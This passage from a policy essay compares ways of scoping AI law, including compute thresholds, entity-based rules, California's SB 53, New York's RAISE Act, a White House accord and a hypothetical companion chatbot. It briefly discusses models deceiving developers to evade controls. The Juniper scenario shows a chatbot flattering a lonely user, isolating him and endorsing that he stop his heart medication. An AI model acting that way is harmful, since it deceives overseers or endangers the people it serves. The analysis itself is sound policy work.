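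Supporters can reply that the law should specify the result instead. Rwanda's drone rules, for example, set a level of safety and leave the method to the company. A financial regulator could give human advisers and chatbots the same hundred test clients and set the same maximum number of unsuitable recommendations for both. Regulators are far from having such a test for therapy, where results take months and people disagree about what counts as success.

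Rules about activities also tend to apply broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect access to jobs, loans and other services. Its definition of a decision was so broad that a company advertising a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. They add that such rules are a poor defence against a model that deceives its users, because users are the least able to detect the deception.

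### A category for AI itself

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think lawmakers are in an "analogy trap". Lawmakers call AI a product, a platform or infrastructure so that they can apply existing rules, but each label leaves out part of what AI does. Data protection law, for instance, treats harm as a violation of one person's rights, which leaves little room to challenge AI's effects on public debate as a whole. Some systems screen job applicants, decide on loans and steer what people read, with little human involvement. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues conclude that the most advanced systems hold power themselves, and that law should treat them as a fourth "societal actor" beside people, the state and enterprises. This category is based on what the systems do and does not make them legal persons.

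The paper uses cryptocurrency as a warning, since American law treats it as property for tax, as a commodity in some markets and sometimes as a security. This isn't obviously a mistake. A racehorse is taxable property, an animal that can carry disease and sometimes an investment sold in shares, and nobody thinks it needs a single legal identity. Putting one thing in several categories does harm only if the duties conflict or leave a gap. The new label also doesn't settle who must act, because a court can't usefully fine a model and the law would still have to choose between the developer and the deployer.

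A new category can also favor the companies it covers. In 2013, after intensive lobbying, California created the category of "transportation network companies" for Uber and Lyft, with fewer obligations than taxi firms had. Crootof and Ard note that other places quickly copied it.

Lawmakers who define advanced AI by the system itself have mostly used a threshold of training compute, as the EU's AI Act does. Caputo (2025) explains that compute was attractive because regulators could track it, the amount used roughly predicted a model's abilities, and only large companies could afford large amounts of it. Training compute now predicts abilities less well because a model can do better by computing for longer when it answers. A developer can also run dozens of small models together, none of them above the threshold.

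Even which operations count toward a threshold is open to argument. Suppose a law applies above 10^26 operations, and a developer uses 7 × 10^25 on its final training run, 2 × 10^25 on versions it abandoned and 2 × 10^25 on generating training text with an older model. The law applies if all of these count, since the total is 1.1 × 10^26, but not if only the final run does. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving out discarded work would let developers manipulate the count.

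A law could name dangerous abilities directly, but then a developer would take on duties by discovering one. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this gives the developer a reason not to look for them.

### Rules for the firms that build the most capable models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer as a whole. Two of their premises are that the leading companies change much more slowly than their models, and that many dangers come from how a company behaves. A company might let a spy steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also have one model that is a skilled agent but knows nothing about pathogens, and a weaker one that knows a great deal about them. A rule about either model alone would miss the danger of using them together.

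Some writers compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe account risky overnight. Regulators also have few experts, and only five to ten American firms work at the frontier of AI, so it makes sense to concentrate on those firms.

Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Such a firm might have to disclose at regular intervals any dangerous new abilities it had found, so nobody would need to decide whether an update was a "new model".

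A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already know this tactic from banking and labour law, and it would be easy to spot among so few firms. The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the frontier would still need its own rules because the newest risks would appear there first, but they admit that they have no very good answer for everyone below the threshold. Their reply is a good reason to have entity-based rules but not to rely on them.

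In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) were more doubtful about thresholds based only on a developer's characteristics. They preferred to combine computing thresholds with other measures, which is roughly what California's legislature did.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply only to those whose corporate group also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act originally used spending on computing as a criterion, but amendments brought it close to the Californian law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although the Hoover Institution (2026) lists both laws as already in effect.

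| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same |
| Internal use | The framework must cover it, and the state gets regular summaries of the risks | The framework must cover it |
| Reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

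CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds another difference, which is that SB 53 protects whistleblowers and the RAISE Act does not.

SB 53 covers internal use much more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. It requires a large developer to plan for the risk that a model it uses only in-house will evade the company's oversight. The public learns less about such a model, because developers don't have to publish a report on a new model until they make it available to others.

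The incident rules are narrower, since most of the events that a developer must report to California involve death, injury or a catastrophe. If an agent breaks into another company's network and hurts nobody, the incident may be reportable only if the agent deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

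Neither law sets a level of safety that developers must meet. The first version of the RAISE Act would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It says that all three leading developers have weakened or worked around their own commitments in the past two years. Under SB 53, a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

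Both laws leave out firms that build services on other companies' models. They also leave out harm to one person at a time, since SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A laboratory with little revenue that trains a very large model has lighter duties in California and is exempt from New York's main ones.

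Congress could replace these laws. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act and a rival blueprint from OpenAI, both from the summer of 2026. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind every frontier developer, with appeals to a supervising agency and then the courts. According to ARI (2026), the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. If so, the federal government already regulates some developers, but a company can't look up whether it is one of them.

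### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the simplest scope of all, a list of companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that asks the companies for "four layers of controls and auditing". Outside evaluators provide some of these checks, and each company's board must provide independent oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules.

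The Accord applies to a list of named signatories, which avoids arguments about counting operations. It also leaves out everyone who did not sign, including Microsoft and Amazon, all foreign developers and all the small firms that rent models. The Accord sets no penalty for signatories that break their promises, though the FTC might be able to treat a broken public promise as consumer deception. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", and the text refers vaguely to future laws. Dickinson's worry about large companies shaping their own rules applies to the Accord as much as to any statute.

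### A companion chatbot from a small firm

Suppose a ten-person firm in Sacramento sells Juniper, a companion chatbot, for $12 a month. The firm rents the model from a large developer and adds a personality, a memory and an instruction to keep users talking. Juniper has no web search and no way to share conversations. A widower of 71 talks to it every evening for half a year. Juniper agrees with him that his friends are tiresome, and he stops seeing them. When he says his heart pills make him tired, Juniper agrees he should stop taking them, and he has a heart attack.

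Under general law, he can sue both companies for negligence without new legislation. Because he was physically injured, he can also try a product liability claim. But the firm may have no money to pay him, and the developer will say that it did not write Juniper's instructions. The prospect of a lawsuit might have made the firm more careful if someone there had considered it.

The same-activity principle covers the conversation about the pills, because doctors have strict duties when they tell a patient to stop his medicine. It applies much less to the other six months, when Juniper was acting as a friend. The law has never licensed friends or made them liable for being bad friends, so there is no old rule to apply equally to Juniper.

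Entity-based rules would cover the developer but not the Sacramento firm. The developer could test how its model behaves after months of conversation, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act direct it towards catastrophes, and the Accord requires nothing specific. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal fails here, but they did not design it for cases like this one. A legislature that enacted it would also need other rules to cover such cases.

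A new category for AI works better, provided it isn't defined by computing power, since that definition would again reach only the developer. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) proposes a class of "socially-aware interactors", with duties of care for both the creator and the deployer. Systems would be classified by the relationships people form with them and reassessed over time, so a general-purpose chatbot could enter the class even if its marketing stayed the same. Measuring those relationships would be expensive for a company of ten people, and parts of the proposal are hard to accept. For example, it would give companion systems limited protection against arbitrary deactivation, which could make it harder to withdraw a harmful one.

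California has already written a more modest category. Its companion chatbot law, SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who offers such a chatbot to users, regardless of the firm's size or who trained the model. The firm must make clear that Juniper is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. Injured users can sue. The law puts duties on the right company before anyone gets hurt, but those duties concern disclosure and suicide. The widower knew he was talking to a machine and never mentioned wanting to die. To help him, the legislature would have to add a duty to test for dependence and dangerous medical advice, and require the developer to give the firm the information it needs to run those tests.
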